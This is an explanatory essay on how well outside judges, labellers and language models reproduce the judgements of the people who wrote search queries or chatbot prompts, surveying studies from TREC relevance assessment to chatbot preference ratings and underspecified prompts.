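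Adding queries helps only if the judges' mistakes favour neither engine. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who search to reach a particular site. Someone who types a bank's name probably wants its home page, but judges who don't realise this may prefer articles about the bank. If this lowers engine A's score by an average of 0.03 per query, its lead of 0.01 becomes a deficit of 0.02. More queries, or more judges of the same kind, would not correct this error.

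A ranking of systems can therefore be right even if many of the judgements behind it are wrong, provided there are enough queries, the systems differ by more than the remaining noise, and the mistakes don't favour one system. A correct ranking may be all a company needs to choose between two engines. But a company that wants to know which searches go badly, or whether a particular result was right, needs accurate individual judgements. Training a model on the judgements falls between these two uses, because random mistakes tend to average out over many examples but shared ones don't.

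Labellers' misreadings of individual prompts therefore probably don't undermine InstructGPT's large win over GPT-3, though they could change the ranking of two similar models.

### Query writers, fellow experts and outsiders

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) divided judges into three classes. Gold judges were experts in the task who had written the queries, silver judges were experts who hadn't written them, and bronze judges were not experts and hadn't written them. The queries came from a TREC track on search within organisations, where an outsider may not know what an employee needs.

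Agreement among the three classes was low, and both the engines' scores and their rankings shifted by small but consistent amounts. Random mistakes would not produce consistent shifts, so the outsiders seem to have had somewhat different standards. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges might not be able to replace the others, because using them changed how engines performed relative to each other. But in the abstract in NIST's record of the same study, listed as Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), *Relevance assessment*, bronze judges "may be able to substitute" with some caution, so the evidence must have been close to the borderline. Gold judges are the preferred choice in both versions.

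Sakai, Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, and acted as the gold judges themselves. The seven researchers wrote 50 queries about things they wanted to know and judged 10,333 query-document pairs. One of five students and one of five professional labellers also judged each pair. The students and professionals saw a sentence in which the writer explained the query, so they had more information about what the writer wanted than most chatbot labellers do.

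The table compares judgements on the 25 queries, half of the total, for which all the judges saw the documents in the same order, with likely relevant ones near the top. Kappa is weighted here so that a disagreement between "relevant" and "highly relevant" counts less than one between "not relevant" and "highly relevant". Tau measures how similar the resulting rankings of 18 systems are. The systems are scored with nDCG, which gives most credit for putting highly relevant documents near the top.

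| Compared with the query writers | Agreement on documents (kappa) | Agreement on ranking of systems (tau) | 95% interval for tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional labellers | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| Students | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.71 |

The students' judgments reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs of systems, compared with an eighth for the professionals. Both shares are much larger than Voorhees's 3%, so a stable ranking isn't guaranteed. Sakai and colleagues had only half as many queries for this comparison, and some of the 18 systems came from the same team and may have been hard to tell apart. They think the professionals did better because they were more motivated and experienced. The professionals spent 41 seconds on each document, while the students spent 21 and the query writers 26. However, the intervals overlap, and the difference in kappa isn't statistically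 significant.

When the researchers split the 25 queries in half at random, the professionals' judgements also ranked the systems more consistently across the two halves (an average tau of 0.49) than the query writers' own judgements did (0.42). This consistency makes the professionals useful judges, but not better informed about what the writers wanted.

Sakai and colleagues also describe an experiment that is closer to a chatbot preference test. In 2013, Alexandra Chouldechova and David Mease had people compare two pages of Google results side by side. People who had written the query chose the better page more reliably than people who hadn't, so a test that used query writers as judges could detect smaller differences between versions of the search engine.

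### Query writers correct themselves

The outsiders in Sakai and colleagues' study judged more documents relevant than the query writers did. The writers accepted 31% of all documents, the professionals 36% and the students 46%. One explanation was that the outsiders didn't understand the queries well enough to reject near misses. The researchers had written the queries themselves, so they could test this.

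The query writers then reconsidered the strongest disagreements on the 25 queries. These were 218 documents that the writer had called not relevant but both outsiders had called relevant, with at least one choosing "highly relevant". The writers reversed 102 of the 218 judgements (46.8%), now calling 68 of the documents relevant and 34 highly relevant. In many of their notes on the highly relevant ones, they admitted a mistake, as in "I don't know why I missed this". Other cases were close calls, such as a page of chicken recipes for someone who had asked for chicken breast recipes.

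The 46.8% applies only to these disputed documents. The writers had called 3,537 documents not relevant on these queries, so the reversals amount to about 3% of those judgements. One writer accounted for 93 of the 218 disputed documents and reversed 30% of them, while the other six together reversed 59% of theirs. All seven knew that two other people had called these documents relevant, which may have made them more willing to change their minds. They were also rereading about nine documents per query, compared with about 200 the first time. They did not recheck documents they had accepted and the outsiders had rejected, so the study doesn't show how often they made the opposite mistake.

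Query writers know what they want, so a first-party rating is better evidence of intent than a third-party one, but writers can still misread a document or lose concentration. Sakai and colleagues suggest hiring motivated outsiders as well as query writers, if there is money for both. The outsiders can point out documents that the writer may have missed, and the writer can decide whether they are relevant. In this study, the writers stood by slightly more than half of their disputed judgements, so a majority vote would have wrongly overruled them on 116 documents.

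### Two judges imagine different searchers

Newer collections often leave out the explanations that came with TREC's early topics. Parry and colleagues studied one of the most popular, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Nobody could ask the Bing users what they had meant. Judges graded short passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). As Sakai and colleagues point out, these original judges hadn't written the queries either.

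Parry and colleagues recruited eight academics who work on search and assigned two to each query. The new judges regraded every passage that had originally scored 1 or more, plus a sample of those that had scored 0, about 1,125 passages each. They didn't see the original grades. They also wrote down what they thought each searcher had wanted, so the researchers could see where the judges' interpretations differed.

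One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Dysarthria is difficulty speaking caused by poor control of the speech muscles. One judge imagined a searcher who wanted to understand how cerebral palsy would affect their brother or sister in future. Another imagined someone with medical knowledge who already knew the terms and only wanted to know which types of dysarthria cerebral palsy causes. This second judge rejected nearly every passage, and agreement among the three judges on this query was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06. Both readings are sensible, but a general explanation of dysarthria might help the first searcher and not the second.

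Judges could also agree on what the searcher wanted and still grade passages differently. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both new judges thought the ideal passage would state the distance or travel time from Charles de Gaulle airport to Paris, but they disagreed about partly useful passages. One accepted a general statement that the airport was near Paris, while the other rejected most passages without travel details. Kappa was 0.08, almost as low as for the query about dysarthria.

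Parry and colleagues report an overlap of 0.15 across the four grades. That figure is doubtful because their detailed results show the same value for four-grade overlap and Cohen's kappa in each of the four groups of judges. The two measures should differ unless chance agreement is zero, so one set of values may be a copying error. When they merged the grades into relevant and not relevant, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.48. Agreement was low with either grading. The new judges agreed with each other more than with the original judges (kappas of 0.34 to 0.47 on the merged grades, compared with 0.28 to 0.31), perhaps because they shared a profession and a set of instructions.

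For three of the queries, the researchers also gave judges a written description of what the searcher needed. The judges still agreed far less on the hardest query than on the one of medium difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the wording of the query mattered most. Three queries are too few to settle this. Other researchers have since tested the effect of supplying missing context for chatbot prompts.

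The ranking of systems nevertheless changed about as little as in Voorhees's study. Tau was 0.897 when Parry and colleagues mixed original and new judgements, and 0.879 when they used only the new judgements, which reversed the order of about 6% of pairs of systems.

### Systems that fell under the new judgements

Despite the high average, the changes were larger for some systems. In many modern search engines, a fast program finds candidate passages and a language model puts them in order. Several systems that used GPT-4o this way fell significantly in the ranking under the new judgements. So did some small models trained to copy a larger model's output, a method called distillation.

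Parry and colleagues suspect that search researchers have overfitted to the original judges. For years, researchers have tested on the same 43 queries, kept the designs that scored well, and used the best systems as teachers for new ones. Each round of selection may favour systems whose results match the original judges' reading of an ambiguous query. This could happen even if nobody trained a model on the judgements, and the queries would then still look like a fair test.

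The researchers also ranked passages by the new judges' average grades and scored that ranking against the original judgements, as they would a search engine's. Its nDCG for the top ten passages was 0.81, while the best systems now reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match the original judges better than other careful people do, and it might have learned the original judges' particular opinions instead of becoming more useful to searchers.

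The falls in rank fit this explanation but don't prove it. The GPT-4o systems fell mainly when they reordered results from an old keyword-matching method, and their rank changed less when they started from a better list. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the order of the passages it receives affects the model. RankZephyr, which also learned from a large language model's rankings, often rose under the new judgements. If learning from such models always meant overfitting to the original judges, RankZephyr should have fallen too.

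The suspicion matters more for chatbots than for the engines in Voorhees's study. The judges read the search results only after they had been submitted, so nobody could have tuned the engines to the judgements. Developers, however, train chatbots directly on labellers' ratings. Stable rankings of search engines are therefore weak evidence that labellers can fairly judge a model trained on their own ratings.

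### Using real searchers to choose the labeller

Thomas and colleagues at Bing had a large set of judgements from people who had wanted an answer themselves, which most developers lack. Employees and contractors had marked results as good, neutral or bad during their ordinary searches, and members of the public had sent feedback. The researchers used these judgements to form about 2.5 million pairs of results, in each of which the searcher preferred one result to the other. The pairs covered about ten languages and fifty countries.

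Thomas and colleagues used this collection to choose a labeller. They tried different instructions for GPT-4, checked how often its labels put the searcher's preferred result first, and kept the instructions that did best. They tested human labellers the same way. The table shows the results relative to Bing's typical crowd workers, who had minimal training. Thomas and colleagues don't report absolute accuracy.

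| Labeller | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | baseline |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 times |
| Bing employees who work on measurement | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 with the best instructions | +28% | one-twentieth |

This test measures whether a labeller is right about individual results, which a ranking of engines does not. It also shows who is wrong when labellers disagree. If Bing had known only that the employees and GPT-4 disagreed, it might have assumed that the model was at fault. The searchers' own choices showed that GPT-4 was right slightly more often. Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Retraining part of its ranking system on the model's labels produced about as much improvement as the company would normally expect in six months.

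GPT-4's agreement with the judges depended heavily on its instructions. On an older TREC collection whose judges had written the topics, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the instructions. Rewordings of the best version that were meant to keep the task the same gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. Thomas and colleagues could not tell from the wording which version would work best, so they needed the query writers' judgements to find out.

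The same experiment shows that an average can hide inaccurate labels. GPT-4's labels ranked 110 search systems much as the query writers' labels did, with a tau between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the measure. The two sets of labels agreed less when used to rank the 250 queries by how badly a system had handled them, with a tau of only 0.42 to 0.44. Part of the gap arises because many queries had similar scores, so small changes reordered them. Even so, a company could use such labels to choose its best engine and still be misled about which searches that engine handles worst.

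Thomas and colleagues warn that an engine tuned to a language model's labels may come to suit that model's quirks. They saw no sign of this at the time, since the model's labels matched searchers' choices more closely than human labels did, but they expect the risk to grow as language models do more of the ranking. The test queries also came with descriptions of what the searcher had wanted, and the researchers expect the labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which lack these descriptions.

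## Conversations rated by the participant and by onlookers

Someone who reads a chatbot transcript doesn't know how it felt to rephrase a question three times, or whether the answer worked when the user tried it. Researchers can measure how participants' ratings differ from onlookers' by asking both groups to rate the same conversations, but few used to collect participants' ratings at all. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on chatbots. Outsiders rated excerpts of dialogue in 16 of them, and people rated a chatbot they had just talked to in only two.

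### Summaries to read and summaries to edit

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people complete five tasks with help from one of four language models. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Davinci was GPT-3 without that training, and Jumbo came from AI21 Labs.

In the summarisation task, 39 crowdworkers corrected a model's one-sentence summaries of news articles, ten per session, and then rated how helpful the model had been. Another 18 people, who had not taken part, rated the uncorrected summaries of 100 articles. They judged whether each summary was relevant, coherent and consistent (everything in it followed from the article).

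| Model | Words participants changed | Helpfulness to participants (1–5) | Consistent, according to outsiders | Relevance to outsiders (1–5) | Coherence to outsiders (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 12.4 | 4.2 | 65% | 4.07 | 4.70 |
| TextBabbage | 16.3 | 3.4 | 89% | 4.15 | 4.51 |
| Davinci | 14.2 | 3.8 | 57% | 3.70 | 4.53 |
| Jumbo | 15.1 | 3.3 | 56% | 3.80 | 4.60 |

Participants edited TextDavinci's summaries least and found it the most helpful, but outsiders rated TextBabbage's summaries by far the most consistent and slightly the most relevant. TextBabbage copied much more than the other models. A typical word in its summaries belonged to a copied passage about 16 words long, compared with four or five words for the others. A copied sentence can't contradict its source, so it easily passes a test of consistency, but participants still had to turn the copied text into a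 good summary. OpenAI's labellers had also liked copying in 2019.

The two groups disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Participants also saw how the summaries changed over a session, which outsiders rating separate summaries could not. Each time the model wrote a new summary, it received the participant's earlier corrections as examples. With TextDavinci, participants made fewer changes as the session went on, while with TextBabbage they made more. The editing evidence is stronger than the ratings, because the 0.8-point gap in helpfulness between these two models is not statistically significant.

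In a metaphor-writing task, participants were again most satisfied with TextDavinci, but outsiders gave the sentences written with it the joint lowest score. None of these differences was significant.

### Help that players overrated

Lee and colleagues also asked 350 people to spend at least half an hour on one of five crossword puzzles and let them question a model by chat. Players rated TextDavinci 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other three models between 1.9 and 2.3. Their puzzle scores give these ratings some support, since they filled in 63% of letters correctly on average with TextDavinci and 47% to 56% with the other models.

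But TextDavinci's advantage in accuracy was significant on only one of the five puzzles. On another, players who used it did significantly worse than players with other models, yet they still rated it more helpful. Each combination of model and puzzle had only about 17 players, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit on the other three. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the puzzle where players did worse with TextDavinci but rated it more helpful.

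Lee and colleagues suspect that players mistook fluent, confident errors for help. For example, one player read in TextBabbage's output that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup, which France won. TextBabbage's players had the lowest accuracy, but rated it about as helpful as Jumbo's players rated Jumbo. Enjoyment probably doesn't explain the ratings, because players rated how helpful the model was for solving the puzzle and answered a separate question about fun.

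When a model helps someone with a crossword, an outsider with the answer key can judge better than the player whether the help was correct. The player is still the better judge of whether the model was pleasant to use or answered the question they meant to ask. A developer could have the player judge both by showing them the solution before asking for a rating. Most chatbot conversations have no answer key, and their consequences may come much later. Someone with high blood pressure may be grateful for a reassuring answer about coffee and never connect it with a bad reading the following month.

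### The same 1,920 conversations, rated twice

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) made a more direct comparison by asking participants and outsiders the same questions. They used an existing collection of 1,920 six-turn conversations between crowdworkers and four chatbots (Blender, MIME, MEED and Plain). Each worker had acted out assigned situations, half happy and half unhappy. The worker then rated the chatbot's politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and good sense, and gave the conversation an overall score from 1 to 3.

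In October 2023, the researchers paid three new workers to read each conversation and rate it in the same way. They rejected a quarter of the readers' assignments, for reasons such as contradictory answers or suspicious completion times. The accepted assignments work out to eight conversations each and took 7.6 minutes on average, so readers spent an average of less than a minute on each conversation and its questions.

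The readers hardly agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic that works for any number of raters and can count a large gap between two scores as worse than a small one:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On the same scale as kappa, it ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall score, barely better than chance.

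The next table shows how strongly outside ratings correlated with the participants' own. One of the outside raters was GPT-4, which the researchers gave detailed instructions. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relationship between two sets of scores fits a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their rank order. Both range from −1 to 1.

| Outside rater | Single conversations (Spearman) | Averages for systems (Pearson) | Averages for systems (Spearman) |
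|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The readers' score for a single conversation only weakly predicts what the participant thought of it. Squaring 0.32 gives about 0.10, so the order of the readers' scores accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the order of the participants' scores. A developer who looked only at the 0.97 would miss this and conclude that the readers were an almost perfect substitute for the participants.

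### How weak ratings produce strong averages

As with the search engines, averaging removes much of the disagreement. With chatbots, it can even hide a complete inability to tell good conversations from bad. Suppose that readers know how good each chatbot is in general, but have no idea which of its conversations went well. Both groups' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 between chatbots and 0.8 between conversations with the same chatbot. The correlation across single conversations is then:

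0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.20

Now average each chatbot's scores over 240 conversations. The variation between conversations shrinks to almost nothing, and the correlation between the averages becomes:

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²/240) = 0.98

These readers would score very well on the second figure, even though they couldn't identify any conversation in which a chatbot had failed its user.

Real readers may do better than this, but Svikhnushina and Pu found that readers' average ratings also lost information. Participants rated chatbots differently in happy and unhappy situations, and the size of that difference varied between chatbots. The readers' ratings showed neither pattern and clearly separated only one chatbot from the rest. A developer relying on them wouldn't have learned which chatbots did worse in one of the two kinds of situation.

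One outlying chatbot can also produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose participants give four chatbots average scores of 1.2, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, and readers give the same four 1.5, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1. Both groups score the first far below the others, which is enough for a Pearson correlation of 0.94. But the readers rank the other three in reverse order, so the Spearman correlation is only 0.20. A developer who used the readers' scores to choose the best chatbot would pick the second, which participants ranked third.

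The study's Spearman correlation of 0.61 for human readers is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The p-values are consistent with correlations computed from eight averages, probably two per chatbot, one for happy situations and one for unhappy ones. If the eight points were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.2 to 0.9 for the human readers' correlation and about 0.3 to 0.97 for GPT-4's 0.83. These intervals overlap so much that GPT-4's advantage in ranking systems could be luck. The evidence is also weaker than eight independent points would provide, because the points come from only four chatbots. Four chatbots can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match the participants' ranking about 4% of the time.

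A result from four chatbots may not carry over to others, either. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways for crowdworkers to rate conversations and found that the best one depended on the kinds of model being compared.

### Whether GPT-4 understood participants better

GPT-4's lead on single conversations is much better supported, because it is based on 1,920 cases. At Bing, GPT-4 had also predicted searchers' preferences better than human labellers did. Svikhnushina and Pu still recommend first-party ratings, but suggest a well-instructed model as a compromise when those ratings cost too much.

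The readers' inconsistency may explain most of the gap. If one reader's score has a reliability of 0.11, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11), or 0.27. Random error then limits that average's correlation with anything else to the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. If the reported 0.32 is for the average of three readers, the average of a very large panel of similar readers would have a correlation of about 0.32/0.52, or 0.62, slightly above GPT-4's 0.58. On this rough estimate, readers as a group understood participants about as well as GPT-4 did, but showing this would take dozens of readers per conversation.

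Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 ratings from outsiders on 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Raters had to imagine themselves as the person looking for a film. The reliability of a single rating was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five raters raised these to 0.69 and 0.41. Outsiders can therefore reach a stable joint opinion, but the study had no ratings from the film seekers to check that opinion against.

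A consistent judge can also agree with inconsistent people more often than those people agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people who chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying agreed with one another on 47% of ratings and with two language models on 59%, partly because people often chose "about the same" and the models rarely did. Without ties, the rates were 65% and 76%. High agreement between a model and outsiders is therefore weak evidence that either has understood the user.

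More skilled human onlookers can reverse this result and come closer to participants' ratings than a model does. *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 31 people each talk to five versions of a health-coaching chatbot. Three experienced human coaches and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then rated the 155 transcripts using the same questionnaires as the participants. The coaches' average was closer to the participants' ratings on three of the four questionnaires, which covered usability, the bond between coach and client, and goal-setting. On those three, agreement with participants was between 0.48 and 0.52 for the coaches and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the fourth, about motivating the client, both scored only about 0.25. Crowdworkers who spend a minute on each transcript are probably a poor guide to how well careful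 human readers can match participants' ratings.

### Who thinks the chatbot sounds like the user

People often like someone who talks the way they do, so a developer might want its chatbot to match each user's style. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, tested whether it matters who judges the match. They collected 314 conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, half about one of the participant's own emotional experiences and half about a topic from Wikipedia. Participants rated how much they liked the conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to theirs. Three outsiders rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user. The table gives Spearman correlations.

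| What the researchers compared | Personal experiences | Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's view of similarity with participant's liking | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outsiders' view of similarity with participant's liking | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Outsiders' liking with participant's liking | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Participants who thought the chatbot sounded like them usually liked the conversation. The outsiders' view of similarity had no significant relationship with participants' liking in either setting. (The text gives a correlation of 0.28 for Wikipedia topics, but the table of results has 0.19.)

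In one conversation about taxes, the participant began rather formally, while the chatbot said things like "Ah" and "huh?" The participant later became more casual. Outsiders rated the pair's similarity 4.3 out of 5, while the participant rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders noticed the two styles converging, while the participant remembered having to adapt.

That explanation is plausible for one conversation, but the outsiders' ratings of similarity were mostly noise, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.07 for personal experiences and 0.09 for Wikipedia topics. Ratings that inconsistent can't correlate strongly with anything, so the study doesn't show that outsiders share a different idea of similarity.

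The participants' high correlations also have a weakness, because the same person gave both ratings within minutes. Somebody who enjoyed a conversation may rate everything about it favourably, a tendency known as the halo effect. Müller and colleagues found a strong halo effect among outsiders, whose ratings of supposedly separate qualities largely reflected a single impression. Numaya and colleagues' own experiment gives some reason to suspect one among participants. They instructed GPT-4o to match the participant's style in some conversations about personal experiences and to differ from it in others, but participants' average similarity ratings were almost identical, at 3.59 and 3.60. On Wikipedia topics, the instruction had a small effect in the expected direction. Training a chatbot to mimic its users because of the 0.75 correlation might not make them like it more.

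### Real conversations and newer chatbots

Svikhnushina and Pu's participants played assigned roles. Someone told to play a person whose dog has died can report how the chatbot's replies felt to read, but has to guess whether they would have comforted a real owner, and so is partly an onlooker too. Lee and colleagues also assigned the tasks, so their participants did not themselves need the summaries they edited.

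The gap also appears when the participants are real users rather than people acting a part. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) studied 687 conversations that real users had with an Amazon voice chatbot and then rated. Amazon's annotators marked each of the chatbot's replies as acceptable or not, and also rated the whole conversation. The share of acceptable replies tracked the annotators' overall ratings reasonably well, but not the users'. The researchers note that annotators could reread the transcript, whereas users may have forgotten parts of a spoken conversation. A mistake that a user has forgotten may affect their rating less than it affects an annotator's.

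*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) studied conversations in which people searched for information, and examined 33 cases where the user's rating and the outsiders' differed by at least two points. Among the cases where the user had suggested improvements, the main cause of the gap was that users and outsiders differed in their patience with the length of the answers. Outsiders also overlooked problems in some replies that users had found impolite or out of date. When the outsiders discussed and revised their ratings, their scores moved closer to the users', but their judgements of which conversation the user had preferred improved much less.

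The chatbots in these comparisons are old, and current models rarely make the crude mistakes that TextBabbage did. With current models, outsiders could be more reliable because there are fewer false answers to mislead a participant, or less reliable because the choice depends more on personal taste when all the answers are competent.

The little recent evidence suggests that outsiders still struggle to predict which replies a participant will prefer. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 emotional conversations between chatbots and 11 people, asking the participants to draw on their own experiences and avoid role play. After each turn, the participant compared three possible replies, including one they had written. Three outsiders predicted these choices for seven of the conversations and were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.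 Eleven language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored between 45% and 65% on the full set.

One of the three outsiders had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched only 60% of their own earlier choices between replies and didn't reproduce their rating of how well the chatbot had suited them. One conversation is weak evidence, but if other participants are as inconsistent, even someone who understood their wishes perfectly would agree with their ratings well under 100% of the time. Lubrano and colleagues therefore treat participants' ratings as a noisy standard.

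Collecting participants' ratings, as companies now do with users' votes on live products, isn't enough for a model to learn what each person wants. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024) describes an automatic evaluator, trained on participants' own scores, that couldn't predict those scores accurately unless it was also given the participant's identity. An ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it would have the same problem even if every rating came from the person who wrote the prompt.

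## Prompts that leave out what the writer needed

Labellers who didn't write the prompt might judge answers better if they knew what it left out. Malaviya and colleagues, who used the coffee question as an example, tested this by showing labellers facts they had invented about the writer.

### How many prompts are underspecified

Researchers sampled 3,580 prompts from five collections that developers use to compare models. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each judged whether knowing more about the writer or the request would help. All three judged that it would help for 1,881 prompts, or 53%.

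That definition is broad, because it includes prompts that anyone could answer without extra facts, as long as those facts can help. GPT-4o sorted the sample by type, counting some prompts under several types. It classed 76% as open-ended, such as a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs, and only 18% as incomplete, such as "What is the best team in the league?", which nobody can answer without knowing the league. InstructGPT's labellers, who were answering a stricter question, had marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of prompts.

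Some factual questions with an answer key also leave out needed information. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find underspecified questions in common question-answering datasets. The model flagged between 16% and just over half of the questions, depending on the dataset. Models did worse on the flagged questions, and improved when the researchers added the missing information without changing the expected answers.

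### An added fact that reverses a preference

For each of the 1,881 prompts, Malaviya and colleagues had models write up to ten follow-up questions that an assistant might ask, each with several possible answers. They kept only questions that all three models considered important. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described a consistent writer. In a check of a sample, 251 people judged 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

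In one prompt, the writer wants help making their first pumpkin pie. The follow-up questions cover diet, servings and time. Suppose answer A explains every step of a classic recipe with evaporated milk and a butter crust, and answer B is a shorter recipe with coconut milk and a dairy-free crust. A labeller who knows only that the writer is a beginner has good reason to choose A, since it explains more and most people eat dairy.

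If the writer needs a dairy-free pie, answer A requires two substitutions that a beginner may not know how to make, so B is the better answer. The labeller's first choice was still sensible given what the prompt said.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced over 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which every context has an alternative that reverses the preference between the same two answers. A reward model given only the prompt and the answers, without the context, can do no better than guess. Because the examples were designed to produce reversals, they don't show how often context would reverse preferences for real prompts.

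### Ratings with and without the missing facts

Malaviya and colleagues compared three conditions:

1. Neither the models nor the judges saw any context.
2. The models answered the bare prompt, but the judges saw the context.
3. Both the models and the judges saw the context.

The study compared three pairs of models with similar rankings on Chatbot Arena. In each condition, three people judged each pair of answers to 100 prompts, which gave 2,700 ratings in total. Five language models also judged the answers to all 1,881 prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the majority preferred each model, with the first-named model's figure first. The remaining prompts were ties.

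| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

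When both the models and the judges had the context, people's preferences reversed for two of the three pairs: GPT-4o overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemma overtook Jamba. But the models had written new answers with that context, so the reversals don't show that labellers had misjudged the original ones. GPT-4o may have made better use of the facts about the writer, which would matter to a developer whose product stores such facts.

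The middle condition is the better test of the labellers because only the judges' information changed. In all three pairs, people preferred the same model as before, while the model judges changed their preference, although they had initially been almost evenly split between Claude and Llama.

The context could change many individual choices without changing the win rates, for example by reversing ten choices in each direction. The human results come from only 80 to 93 prompts per condition, because Malaviya and colleagues left out prompts without a majority. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, chance alone would produce a shift as large as either of the two human reversals about one time in 25 or 30.

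Adding context also changed the judges' instructions. Model judges without context only had to choose the better answer, while those with context had to check each answer against the writer's stated needs and choose the one that met more of them. People also went through the needs one by one before giving an overall preference. Some of the effect may therefore come from having a checklist, especially for the model judges, which almost never declared a tie once they had one.

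The agreement results have the same problem. The share of human ratings that matched the majority was 66% to 71% without context, 71% to 75% when only the judges had it, and 74% to 76% when the models being judged had it too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant. The model judges' agreement rose by 3 to 11 points, and all the increases were significant.

Even with context, agreement was close to the 75% that three people would reach by picking a winner at random. However, random choices would produce only 63% agreement if people also picked a tie a third of the time. The models in each pair were closely matched, so many of the choices were probably difficult.

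Judges also had to explain their choices, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into those about surface features, such as style, tone and length, and those about content. When judges had context, the share about surface features fell by 5 to 7 points. This is consistent with labellers falling back on style when they don't know what the writer needs. But some of the fall came from the method, because the researchers counted "it fits the context" as a reason about content, and judges could give that reason only when they had context.

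### Whom the default answer suits

An answer written without any information about the writer will still suit some people better than others. To find out which people, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 prompts without context for each of several characteristics, such as age or income. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of writer. It gave higher ratings for people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

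The researchers describe this as a possible bias towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) users. They didn't test formal education. The closest thing they measured was knowledge of the topic, and the default answers suited people with a basic understanding better than they suited experts.

The evidence is also weaker for income than for culture. The researchers asked people to rate answers to 25 prompts for each of three characteristics, and compared their ratings with Gemini's. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. If the bias is real, a labeller who resembles the default reader will find these answers complete and may not notice that they assume a certain budget or kind of kitchen.

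### A simulated user who knows the full request

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied missing information in tasks whose results can be checked with a program or against a fixed list of requirements. They tested computer-use agents, models that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as booking a stay or comparing products. Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played the user. It received the full instruction for one of 74 tasks and the profile of one of 44 invented people, and asked for help as that person might. It could leave out requirements or add its own. The agent saw only the conversation.

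Nine agents met 69% of the requirements on average when they received the original instructions, and 44% when they received the simulated users' versions. After each run, the simulated user rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5.

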